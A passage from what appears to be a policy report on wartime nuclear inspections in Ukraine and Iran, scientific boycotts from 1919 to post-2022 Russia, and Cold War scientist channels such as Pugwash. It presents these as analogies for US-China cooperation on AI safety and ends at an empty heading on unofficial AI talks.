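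### Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops occupied the site of the former Chornobyl power plant on 24 February 2022, the first day of the invasion. The IAEA had monitoring equipment there, mainly to watch over spent fuel, that normally sent data to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. Within two weeks the data stopped arriving. Such equipment can keep recording without a link, but the agency could not see the results, and inspectors could not safely travel to the site to collect them. Technicians restored the transmission later that spring, after the Russian troops had left. The gap caused little alarm about theft because spent fuel is heavy and dangerously radioactive. A similar gap at a store of enriched uranium, which a few trucks could empty, would have been much more serious.

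Russian forces took the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, Europe's largest, on 4 March 2022, after a firefight that set a training building on fire. Ukrainian staff kept running it under Russian guard, and Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, later claimed control. The IAEA does not recognise that claim, so it still treats the plant as Ukrainian and applies Ukraine's safeguards agreement there.

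Inspectors took six months to reach the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Ukraine insisted that they travel through territory it held, because a route through Russia might imply that the plant was Russian, and Moscow eventually agreed. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, led the first team across the front line on 1 September 2022 despite shelling nearby. Some of the team stayed, and the agency has had staff at the plant ever since. It later stationed staff at Chornobyl and Ukraine's other three nuclear power plants. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) reports that the agency had sent 217 missions by the end of August 2025, with up to 14 people in the country at once.

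Rotating the IAEA team at Zaporizhzhia is the most dangerous part of the mission's work. In December 2024 a drone hit an IAEA car on the road to the plant during a rotation, but no one was hurt. In early 2025 a new team arrived through Russian-held territory for the first time, and Ukraine protested that Moscow had forced a breach of its sovereignty. That June, Grossi met the head of Rosatom in Kaliningrad to discuss safe passage. Rotations at Zaporizhzhia still ran late that summer because of the fighting, while those at the other four sites went as planned. Each delay keeps a tired team at the plant longer and gives whoever controls the road some influence over the mission.

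### What the inspectors could see

The inspectors have been most useful when one side made an alarming accusation that they could check. In October 2022 Russia claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Ukraine invited the IAEA to the places Russia had named, and within about two weeks inspectors reported that they had found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. In July 2023 Ukraine's president warned that Russian troops had placed objects resembling explosives on the roofs of reactor buildings at Zaporizhzhia. Russia kept the inspectors off the roofs for about a month, then let them onto two, where they found no explosives. They had already seen mines between the plant's inner and outer fences.

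Both accusations got the same kind of answer, but Ukraine wanted a quick inspection and Russia did not. The month's delay made the result less conclusive, because someone could have removed the objects in the meantime.

The inspectors have had less success in establishing who is responsible for attacks. In April 2024 drones struck the plant, including the dome over one of the reactors. IAEA staff confirmed the damage but did not say which side had launched the drones. When a power line is cut, the agency usually says that the cause was "reportedly" military activity. This caution frustrates both governments, but it probably helps keep the mission there, since Russia could end it and Ukraine could block the route from its side.

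In September 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told its board that Russian restrictions on access and information limited what its team at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant could assess. The team reported frequent explosions, gunfire inside and outside the perimeter, and Russian troops and military equipment on the site. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has listed seven conditions for nuclear safety in wartime, such as intact buildings and a secure power supply. The team judged that the fighting had wholly or partly compromised six of them.

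### Ceasefires to repair power lines

The Zaporizhzhia plant generates no power but needs electricity to cool the fuel in its reactors, according to Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026). Ten lines supplied it before the war. By late 2026 it depended on one, Ferosplavna-1, because its main line had been out of service since 24 March, according to Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026).

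The Ferosplavna-1 power line to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant failed on 25 November. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) counts this as the 28th time in the war that the plant has had to rely on its diesel generators. The IAEA had counted nine by July 2025, so the plant lost outside power about five times as often in the last 17 months as in the first 40. The inspectors could describe this decline but not stop it, because their presence at the reactors did not protect power lines many kilometres away.

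Four of the plant's 19 emergency generators started automatically. To save fuel, operators shut down two, turned off the site's heating and ran the cooling pumps only when temperatures required it. They had enough diesel for more than ten days. The plant then received another 100 tonnes, reportedly its first delivery since March.

The IAEA's remedy is a local ceasefire, a promise by both armies not to fire around a damaged line while crews repair it. The agency had arranged nine by early December 2026. The table shows four for which the dates are public:

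| Loss of power | Ceasefire | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2025: last remaining line | October 2025 | Repairs began after nearly four weeks |
| 10 February 2026: backup line | Fifth | Line restored on 5 March |
| 20 August 2026: all outside power | Seventh, from 5 September | Power restored after 18 days |
| 25 November 2026: last remaining line | Ninth, from 5 December | Crews completed repairs the same day |

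Each ceasefire needs practical cooperation between enemies. The power lines cross the Dnieper, which forms part of the front, and a break may be on either bank. Crews first have to clear mines. Technicians from Ukraine's grid operator did the repairs in January 2026, according to the IAEA's *Update 337*. In December the head of Rosatom said that his operators were working "together with Ukrainian specialists". IAEA staff watch the work, so neither army has to rely on the other's account of it.

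In September, disputes between the Russian and Ukrainian authorities threatened to delay reconnection even after the power line was repaired, according to The Straits Times' *Brokered ceasefire comes into effect for repairs at Ukraine’s occupied nuclear plant* (2026).

Russia and Ukraine agree to these ceasefires because a nuclear accident could contaminate land that both want, and because each ceasefire is a small concession that covers a small area for a short time. Either army would notice at once if the other broke it. Grossi also wants a deal to repair the main line and an end to attacks on electrical equipment. Neither side has agreed to either, and a lasting ban would be a bigger concession, since both treat the electricity grid as a military target.

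### Iran in June 2025

Iran had been restricting inspectors for years before the war ended most inspections. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Iran also barred them from the workshops where it makes centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA still cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has.

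On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-country board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. That day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to see it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the new plant is.

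The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but they also left the IAEA unable to track the uranium those plants had produced. The agency estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from the 90% considered weapons grade. Inspectors had directly verified 432.9 kilograms of it. By the agency's measure, the stock would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe most of it is still intact. Diplomats think much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, but nobody has confirmed where it is now.

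The IAEA stopped inspecting in Iran when the attacks began and decided by the end of June to withdraw its staff for their safety, though accounts often say that Iran expelled them. Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation on 25 June, and the president signed the law on 2 July. The law required Iran's Supreme National Security Council to approve future visits, so Iran decided which sites inspectors could return to. Grossi responded that a domestic decision did not change Iran's treaty obligations, according to UN News (2025).

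### The Cairo agreement and the war of 2026

Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on how inspections would resume. It covered all declared facilities, including the bombed ones, and Iran promised to report on the condition of the damaged sites and the material in them. Before the end of the month, Britain, France and Germany had triggered the return of UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

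Iran let inspectors into many undamaged facilities that autumn, according to the IAEA (2025). But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reported that it took no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium, and Iran formally ended the agreement the same day. This is another example of linkage, since Iran had accepted a technical plan for inspections and then abandoned it over sanctions and the board's vote.

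In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels in commercial satellite images and asked to visit. Iran refused, citing the earlier attacks. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the IAEA halted inspections for the second time. The stated aim of the attack was to prevent Iran from building a bomb, but three months later the agency's assessment of the nuclear programme had barely changed, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). The agency could still report damage visible in satellite images, but not the size or location of the uranium stock.

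The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad in June. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA accused the United States of violating the memorandum three weeks later and resuming its attacks (Najafi 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*).

The latest IAEA report, sent to member states on 13 November 2026, describes almost no progress. Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant in the previous quarter. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities, but it promised to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed. At the board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge for a year and a half (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections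 resume*).

### Iran's accusation and the agency's reply

Iran accuses the IAEA of helping its attackers, partly by giving Israel a pretext with its critical report and the board vote of June 2025. In interviews after the war, Grossi replied that nobody could believe an IAEA report had caused the conflict, and that little in the report was new. His second point is fair, since the agency had complained about Iran's conduct for years. But Israel began bombing the day after the vote, so it is easy to see why Iranians connected the two.

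The more serious accusation is that inspection data reached the people choosing targets. Shortly before the June war, Iranian state media published documents that, they said, showed the IAEA passing scientists' names to Israel, which later killed some of them. Iran has not offered evidence that outsiders could check. Its recent official language is milder. In a letter that Liechtenstein describes, Iran objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to ensure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" its data. The IAEA is required to keep safeguards information confidential.

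Inspection data probably helped the attackers somewhat, even without leaks of secret information. The agency's quarterly reports listed Iran's facilities and its stocks of enriched uranium. The United States received these reports as a board member, and they regularly became public. Israel also had excellent sources of its own and had stolen part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. Iran had some reason to be suspicious of inspections, because American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying in the 1990s. A government that has just been bombed may decide that further inspections are too risky without proof that earlier ones helped the attackers.

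Iran also makes a legal argument. Reza Najafi, the ambassador, argues that Iran has not suspended its obligations but cannot carry them out. He cites the rules on impossibility of performance and fundamental change of circumstances in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Russia also used the second rule over New START. Najafi adds that the IAEA stopped inspections first, also because of the danger. The agency acknowledges that the attacks created "an unprecedented situation" but holds that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

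Najafi's claim that Iran has suspended nothing is hard to reconcile with the law that its president signed. The argument that inspections are too dangerous is stronger, especially during the bombing, but it does not apply to everything Iran has refused. In February 2026, before the new war, the IAEA offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at Iran's atomic energy headquarters in Tehran instead of at the site. The meeting did not happen, though it would not have required anyone to go near a damaged building.

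### Why Ukraine kept its inspectors

Control of the site explains part of the difference. Russia holds the Zaporizhzhia plant, but Ukraine owns it, and both want inspectors there. Ukraine wants them because it has no other independent source inside, while Russia wants them to witness Ukrainian shelling and see that the plant is run competently. Either government would also look guilty if it forced them out. In Iran, by contrast, one government controlled every site and could refuse access.

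Ukraine and Iran were both attacked, so an attack does not by itself make a country shut out inspectors. It matters more whether the attacker wanted to destroy the material that inspectors were counting. Russia did not invade Ukraine to eliminate its reactor fuel, and an accurate count of that fuel does not help Russian commanders choose targets. The United States and Israel went to war largely over Iran's enrichment programme. A new inspection would show them how much uranium had survived and where it was, and Iran could reasonably expect them to use that information.

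Bushehr is a useful test of this explanation because only the site differs. The plant is no safer than many of the facilities Iran has closed. In 2026 an attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, yet inspectors worked at the plant in early June and again in September. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5%, so its inventory is already known and of little use for a bomb. Iran therefore seems to be protecting information more than people, although its ambassador cites safety.

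Iran's secrecy may protect the uranium from another strike, but it makes one more likely. The United States and Israel cannot tell whether Iran is hiding the material or is unable to reach it. As long as they doubt Iran's account, they have a reason to keep threatening its nuclear sites, and Iran cites those threats as its reason for keeping inspectors out.

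## Boycotts of enemy scientists, from 1919 to Russia after 2022

Scientists have often shut out their foreign colleagues in wartime. This matters for AI because researchers share many of their methods for testing and controlling models through papers and conferences. The exclusion of German scientists after the First World War is a fairly close analogy for a split between American and Chinese AI researchers, since German and Allied scientists both did some of the best work in the world, as American and Chinese AI researchers do now. The exclusion of Russian science since 2022 is a looser analogy, because the countries that imposed it are not at war with Russia and depended on its science much less than the Allies had depended on Germany's.

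### The exclusion of Germany

In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto defending their army's conduct in Belgium, where German troops had killed civilians and burned the university library at Leuven. The manifesto quickly soured relations, and that same month the British chemist William Ramsay was already calling for "restrictions of the Teutons" after the war (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018, *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*).

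Shortly before the armistice, Allied scientists declared that they could not resume personal relations with their enemies until the Central Powers, led by Germany, could rejoin "the concert of civilized nations". In 1919 they founded the International Research Council to organise scientific cooperation, and its statutes excluded the defeated countries. The council also persuaded associations and congresses outside its control to do the same. Organisers barred Germans from every international congress in 1919 and from about 85 per cent in 1920, but from only about half by 1924.

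Mathematicians moved their 1920 congress from Stockholm to Strasbourg, which France had just recovered from Germany, and invited no Germans. They invited none to the 1924 congress in Toronto either. The organisers of the Solvay conferences, small meetings of leading physicists, also excluded Germans, except for Albert Einstein. He declined the 1924 invitation because they had invited none of his German colleagues.

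Scientists on the winning side disagreed about the exclusion. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy opposed it, while the council's French president, Émile Picard, was among its firmest defenders. Neutral scientists proposed readmitting the Central Powers in 1922, but the Allied majority voted the proposal down. The council lifted the ban in June 1926, about half a year after the Locarno treaties had settled Germany's western borders.

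Germany's academies then declined the invitation to join. Individual German scientists returned sooner. In 1928, almost ten years after the war ended, 106 German mathematicians attended the congress in Bologna, although some of their colleagues had urged them to stay away. They were the largest delegation after Italy's. David Hilbert told the congress that for mathematics "the whole cultural world is a single country".

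### What the split did to science

Iaria and colleagues measured the damage using 35,126 papers published in 160 leading journals between 1905 and 1930. They sorted each paper's references to recent research by whether the research came from the author's own country, another country in the same camp, or the enemy camp. After 1914 the enemy camp's share fell by 22 percentage points relative to the home share, a drop of about 85 per cent from its pre-war level. The share from other countries in the author's own camp fell by only 7 points.

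Scientists seem to have cited less new enemy research because they had not seen it. If they had been refusing to cite it, they should also have stopped citing the enemy's older papers, but citations to foreign work from before the war did not fall. Date stamps on journals at Harvard's library show that a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, 500 days in 1917 and still 100 days in the early 1920s.

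To test whether isolation made scientists less productive, the economists then compared fields that had relied on top research from the enemy camp with fields that had relied on research from home. Before the war, 32 per cent of American biochemists' citations to top research went to the enemy camp, mostly to Germany, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than would have been expected from the biologists' record. The losses were about twice as large for scientists who had relied on the best 1 per cent of research as for those who had relied on the best 3 per cent, and the most productive scientists lost the most.

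The study also measured the effect on invention by searching 2.5 million US patents for new words that scientists had introduced in paper titles, such as "magnetron". Scientists whose fields had depended on the enemy camp's best work introduced fewer words that later appeared in patents, and they produced less research that earned a Nobel nomination.

War also takes students, money and attention away from science. The estimates hold up when the economists allow for deaths, fighting on a country's territory, and anything that affected one field in one camp in a given year. But productivity also fell, by about half as much, in fields that had relied on friendly foreign countries, and for the top 1 per cent of research the difference between the two falls is not statistically significant. The study also cannot isolate the harm done by the boycott, because the boycott began when the war ended.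 The gap in citations was 22 points during the war, 25 during the boycott and 19 afterwards, which suggests that the boycott prolonged damage the war had already done.

The boycott also hurt the countries that imposed it. The fall in citations was somewhat larger for Allied papers than for Central Powers papers, unsurprisingly, since German scientists had won more than 40 per cent of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. A ban on Chinese researchers would also cut American researchers off from a leading source of ideas. But scientists now read one another's papers online within hours, so a conference ban would do much less harm than government secrecy that kept the papers from appearing.

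### Russia since 2022

Germany's main research organisations froze their Russian partnerships the day after the invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022 the European Commission stopped paying Russian bodies in its research programme, and in June the White House told federal agencies to wind down projects with Russian state institutes. These cuts applied mainly to institutions, and most governments left individual scientists free to keep in touch with Russian colleagues.

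CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, moved more slowly. It suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion but let their cooperation agreement run to the end of its term. Such agreements last five years and renew automatically unless one side gives written notice at least six months before expiry, according to CERN (2023). CERN's council voted in December 2023 not to renew, and the agreement ended on 30 November 2024.

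Before the war, nearly 7 per cent of CERN's roughly 18,000 researchers had links to Russian institutions, according to AP's *Atom-smashing CERN to 'terminate' work with Russia, Belarus*. Their departure left other members to find 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running experiments and 50 million francs' worth of equipment for upgrades, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

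CERN made two exceptions. The first was for Russian nationals who worked for institutes outside Russia, as World Nuclear News reported in *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*. CERN helped colleagues find such posts, especially colleagues who had signed statements against the Russian government, and about 90 succeeded.

The second exception was the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, which has 16 member countries but gets nearly 80 per cent of its budget from Russia. In June 2024 the CERN council fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed to exclude the institute. Many countries abstained, and Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reported that only Hungary clearly opposed exclusion. Cooperation continued, but without new projects or participants.

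Russia also remained in two much larger projects. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor being built in France by members including the United States, China, Russia and the European Union. The members supply much of it as custom-made parts, and Russia shipped a giant magnet coil from St Petersburg in November 2022. The International Space Station depends on Russian engines to stay in orbit, while Russia's part of the station draws power from the American part. In July 2022 a new head of the Russian space agency said the country would leave after 2024, but Russia later agreed to stay until 2028.

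| Project | Russia's standing | What partners needed from Russia | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Observer with a five-year agreement | Staff, money and equipment, all replaceable | Ended in 2024 |
| Dubna institute's work with CERN | Separate agreement with an international body | Little | Continued without new projects |
| ExoMars, a European Mars rover | Agreement between space agencies | Launch and landing craft | Ended in 2022; launch delayed to at least 2028 |
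| ITER | Full member by treaty | Custom-made parts | Continued |
| Space station | Partner by treaty | Engines that hold its orbit | Continued |

Russia's legal standing in each project explains much of the difference in outcomes. CERN's members could remove Russia by declining to renew an agreement, while the ITER treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. Physical dependence also matters, but ExoMars suggests that it is not enough. The European Space Agency needed a Russian lander and still ended the partnership, because a rover can be stored for six years, unlike a space station with a crew on board. Dependence therefore seems to protect cooperation best when a pause would destroy something that both sides want to keep.

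No treaty or shared equipment supports AI cooperation between the United States and China. A jointly built testing centre would be harder to abandon than talks, but neither government is likely to want to depend that much on its rival's engineers.

### Arguments for and against a boycott

Solidarity with the victims is the simplest argument for a boycott. Russia's union of university rectors publicly backed the invasion in March 2022, much as German professors backed their army in 1914. Thousands of Russian scientists, however, signed a letter against the war. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on one of CERN's experiments, told Physics Today that the issue was cooperation with institutes that support the war and do military work.

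She also made the argument about military help, since by her count Dubna works with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for acquiring goods for the military. This argument is fairly weak for particle physics and much stronger for AI, since an army can use the same chips and models as a university. Even safety research could help an enemy, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would also make it a more reliable weapon.

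There is no good evidence for a third hope, that isolating scientists will put pressure on their government. Russia was still fighting in late 2026, and the scientific boycott was a small addition to sanctions on its banks and oil. The German academies' refusal in 1926 suggests that exclusion had hardened opinion among the people it was meant to shame.

Opponents of the boycott worry more about what comes afterwards. A policy researcher writing for Social Science Space (2022) accepts that democracies must respond to the invasion, but warns that cutting ties slows work on long-term global problems and makes later collaboration less likely. Sasha Glazov, a physicist from Dubna who works in Hamburg, fears that young Russians without access to CERN will turn to Asia or to military work. Hannes Jung, also in Hamburg, wants to keep ties with Dubna as a channel of communication.

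Gerson Sher, who promoted scientific ties with Moscow for half a century, supports the break. He pointed out that this is "a hot war", unlike the Cold War, when some scientists kept meeting unofficially. He expects relationships to resume when the war ends. They probably will eventually, but after 1918 the official ban lasted more than seven years beyond the end of the fighting.

### AI conferences and Chinese authors

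In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, briefly barred papers from many Chinese institutions. The organisers wrote in the conference handbook that they would not review or publish papers from organisations in a US government sanctions database, which included Huawei and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. Four days later they withdrew the rule and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. NeurIPS (2026) apologised for the "alarm and impact" and said that it had never intended to go beyond what the law required.

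The reaction in China continued after the apology. On the day of the reversal, the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists, announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop paying for scholars to attend the conference and would no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in its funding applications. It kept that position afterwards. The China Computer Federation urged members to disengage, and some senior researchers gave up their roles at the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

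Chinese institutions were in a strong position to retaliate because NeurIPS depends on them. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented at the conference, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). One Chinese scientist said that many peers would not submit in 2026, for fear that it would look "politically incorrect" at home. Those peers may have been a minority. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026) reported in August that when the computer federation downgraded IJCAI, another AI conference, Chinese authors still submitted the most papers, though visa problems kept many of them from attending.

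Less visible restrictions probably matter more than boycotts. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that US-China collaboration on AI peaked in 2019. In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation announced that, from the 2027 fiscal year, it would bar the researchers it funds from working with organisations on Washington's restricted lists (Hsiao, 2026, *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*). A grant holder could then no longer run a joint safety test with a listed Chinese laboratory.

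The corrected NeurIPS rule could also become much stricter without any change in its wording. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* still bars anyone on the US Treasury's main sanctions list, and anyone affiliated with them, because the organisers regard peer review as a service that the law forbids them to provide to those people. In 2004 the Treasury told an engineers' association that it needed no licence to review and edit papers from Iran, but that ruling concerned a country under embargo, not blacklisted organisations. Skoltech, a Russian university with a strong AI programme, has been on the main list since August 2022. If Washington added Huawei or Alibaba during a crisis over Taiwan, the organisers would have to turn away their researchers too.

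## Scientists who kept talking during the Cold War, and their successors in AI

During the Cold War, a small group of American, Soviet and other scientists met regularly to discuss their governments' nuclear weapons. Their meetings are a close analogy for today's unofficial talks on AI, because in both cases experts from rival powers discussed a danger they understood better than their leaders did. Like the Moscow hotline, though, these contacts survived hostility but were never tested by direct war between the superpowers.

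### How the Pugwash conferences worked

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that he, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists had signed. It warned of the hydrogen bomb and urged scientists to meet. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, gathered in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The conferences that followed took the village's name and still continue.

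The Pugwash organisers invited scientists as individuals, not as representatives of governments, according to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018). A small committee chose the guests. The discussions were private, so participants could speak fairly freely, but each conference published a statement of its findings that governments could read.

*The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) explains that Pugwash's organisers tried to include Western scientists with ties to the political establishment, partly to gain access to ministers and partly to rebut the charge that Pugwash was a Soviet front. The organisers liked to say that scientists could set national loyalties aside, but participants often took positions along East-West lines, and the Communist states sent what amounted to official delegations.

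### How an argument about missile defence reached Moscow

At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. An opponent could overwhelm these defences by building more warheads, which would speed up the arms race. Defences would also make a crisis more dangerous by giving each side a reason to strike first, because they would work better against the weakened retaliation of a country that had already been hit than against a full attack.

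According to Rani's case study *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, the head of the Soviet delegation was sceptical in January but more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists. The study tests the account in *Unarmed Forces*, a 1999 book by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. Von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, names two Soviet scientists who helped to persuade their government: Lev Artsimovich, who led the country's fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

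Persuading the Soviet government to limit missile defences took years. At a summit in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still told the Americans that defence was moral and offence immoral. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a smaller US-Soviet study group that had grown out of Pugwash. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two missile defence sites, and the two governments later reduced this to one.

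There is strong evidence that American scientists changed the minds of Soviet scientists, but much weaker evidence that those scientists changed the minds of Soviet leaders. Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. Soviet leaders may already have concluded that missile defence would not work, in which case they gave up little by signing the treaty and the scientists made little difference. Or they may still have had hopes for it, and then the scientists' argument was probably crucial. Evangelista favours the second explanation. Too few records survive of the advice Soviet leaders received to rule out either one.

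Soviet scientists claimed credit for arms control agreements. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes a 1972 memorandum from Millionshchikov's papers that traces several, including the ABM Treaty, to Pugwash proposals. But Millionshchikov was reporting on his own project, so he had reason to overstate its influence.

On either explanation, Pugwash passed an existing American policy idea to people whom Soviet leaders trusted, at a time when those leaders wanted an arms agreement anyway. This role is modest but probably realistic for AI talks.

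### Joint technical work

Scientists from the two blocs also worked together on specific technical problems. In July and August 1958, experts appointed by eight governments met in Geneva to work out whether a nuclear test ban could be checked. They kept working after American marines landed in Lebanon in mid-July. They concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships, along with some inspections, could detect explosions down to about five kilotons.

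The agreement soon broke down. New American data showed that underground explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and the Soviet government refused to reopen the findings. The two governments argued for years about how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned only the tests that each side could detect for itself, which excluded underground tests. A joint finding about how to test AI models could go out of date just as quickly, so an agreement based on one would need a procedure for revising it.

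In 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear tests and asked Washington to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a halt. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, one of Gorbachev's advisers, then suggested that a private American organisation might do the checking (von Hippel, 2013, *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, agreed. In July 1986, two months after a planning workshop in Moscow, its seismologists set up the first of three stations near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

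The speed mattered because many members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, disliked the idea of letting Americans in without getting anything in return. When Gorbachev asked whether the project should go ahead, Velikhov told him that the Americans were "already here". A private group could move before either bureaucracy had time to object, and the US government did not have to endorse the group's work.

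The stations weakened the argument that nobody could verify a test ban, and the House of Representatives called for a mutual halt with inspections. But the United States kept testing until 1992. The governments did copy the method in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. In 1990 they agreed on new checks for a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests.

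Velikhov also helped arrange an experiment on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea in July 1989. The United States was resisting limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, arguing that inspectors could not tell them from ordinary ones. An American team detected gamma rays from a warhead on the ship, and a Soviet helicopter detected its neutrons from up to 70 metres away. The results resolved the technical objection, but the United States did not change its position. The START treaty of 1991 set no verified limit on these missiles, and the two countries made only a separate political promise to keep no more than 880 each. Von Hippel, who took part in this work and clearly admires his Soviet partners, deserves credit for reporting the disappointing result.

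The eradication of smallpox was the greatest success of US-Soviet scientific cooperation. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate the disease. An American doctor, D. A. Henderson, ran the intensified campaign from 1967, the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States paid for much of the work in West and Central Africa. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, five months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

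During the campaign to eradicate smallpox, the Soviet military was producing the virus as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992. The campaign succeeded anyway because it did not depend on Soviet honesty about weapons. Health workers could see for themselves whether the vaccine worked and whether new cases appeared. Rival governments could probably cooperate in a similar way against criminals who use AI, but they would learn little about each other's military programmes from it.

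### State control and the break of 1980

Critics of Pugwash objected that its Soviet participants could not speak freely. The Communist Party decided who could attend, tried to use the conferences for propaganda, and monitored what its delegates said. At least one Soviet participant was a KGB agent. The historian Fabian Lüscher, whose work Rani summarises, argues that Soviet scientists had to balance the risk of losing permission to travel if they contradicted their government too openly against the risk of losing credibility with Western colleagues if they only repeated its positions. Chinese scientists dropped out in the 1960s and did not return until 1985.

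State control made the Soviet participants less candid but more useful. The scientists Moscow allowed to travel were those its leaders trusted, so they could report what they heard to people in power. Evangelista notes that Soviet scientists had privileged access to their leaders, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups for attention.

The cost was that the channel excluded people who disagreed with the state. In January 1980 the Soviet authorities exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov to the city of Gorky after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan. Washington was already cutting official contacts over the invasion, and thousands of Western scientists pledged to stop cooperating with the Soviet Union until it freed Sakharov and other dissidents. These protests did not end every contact:

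| Channel | What happened |
|---|---|
| Joint seminars of the two national academies | The American academy suspended them in February 1980 |
| Government agreements on science | Washington cut back meetings, then let the agreements on space, energy, and science and technology expire in 1982 |
| Visits by individual scientists | Continued on a smaller scale |
| Pugwash conferences | Continued |
| Academies' talks on arms control | Began in 1981 |

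The American academy opened a dialogue on nuclear weapons about a year after suspending ordinary seminars with the same Soviet partner. Its members seem to have treated general scientific cooperation as a benefit they could withhold, and talks about nuclear war as something both countries needed. If that distinction holds for AI, talks about preventing accidents might survive a crisis that ended joint research.

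Some contacts grew as relations worsened. After President Reagan announced his "Star Wars" missile defence plan in March 1983, a group of Soviet scientists wrote to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their minds about missile defence. The Americans had not, and von Hippel and others travelled to Moscow that November, the same month Soviet negotiators walked out of official talks on missiles in Europe.

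Gorbachev let Sakharov return to Moscow in December 1986, when the Soviet Union was refusing deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan limited his Star Wars missile defense program. Sakharov argued publicly that the American system would never be of military use, so the Soviet Union should negotiate the cuts without waiting for limits on it. The Soviet leadership adopted that position two weeks later, according to *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* in Physics Today. Other advisers were pressing for the same change, so Sakharov may not have been decisive, but for seven years official discussions had excluded one of the people best qualified to make the argument.

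### Unofficial talks on AI

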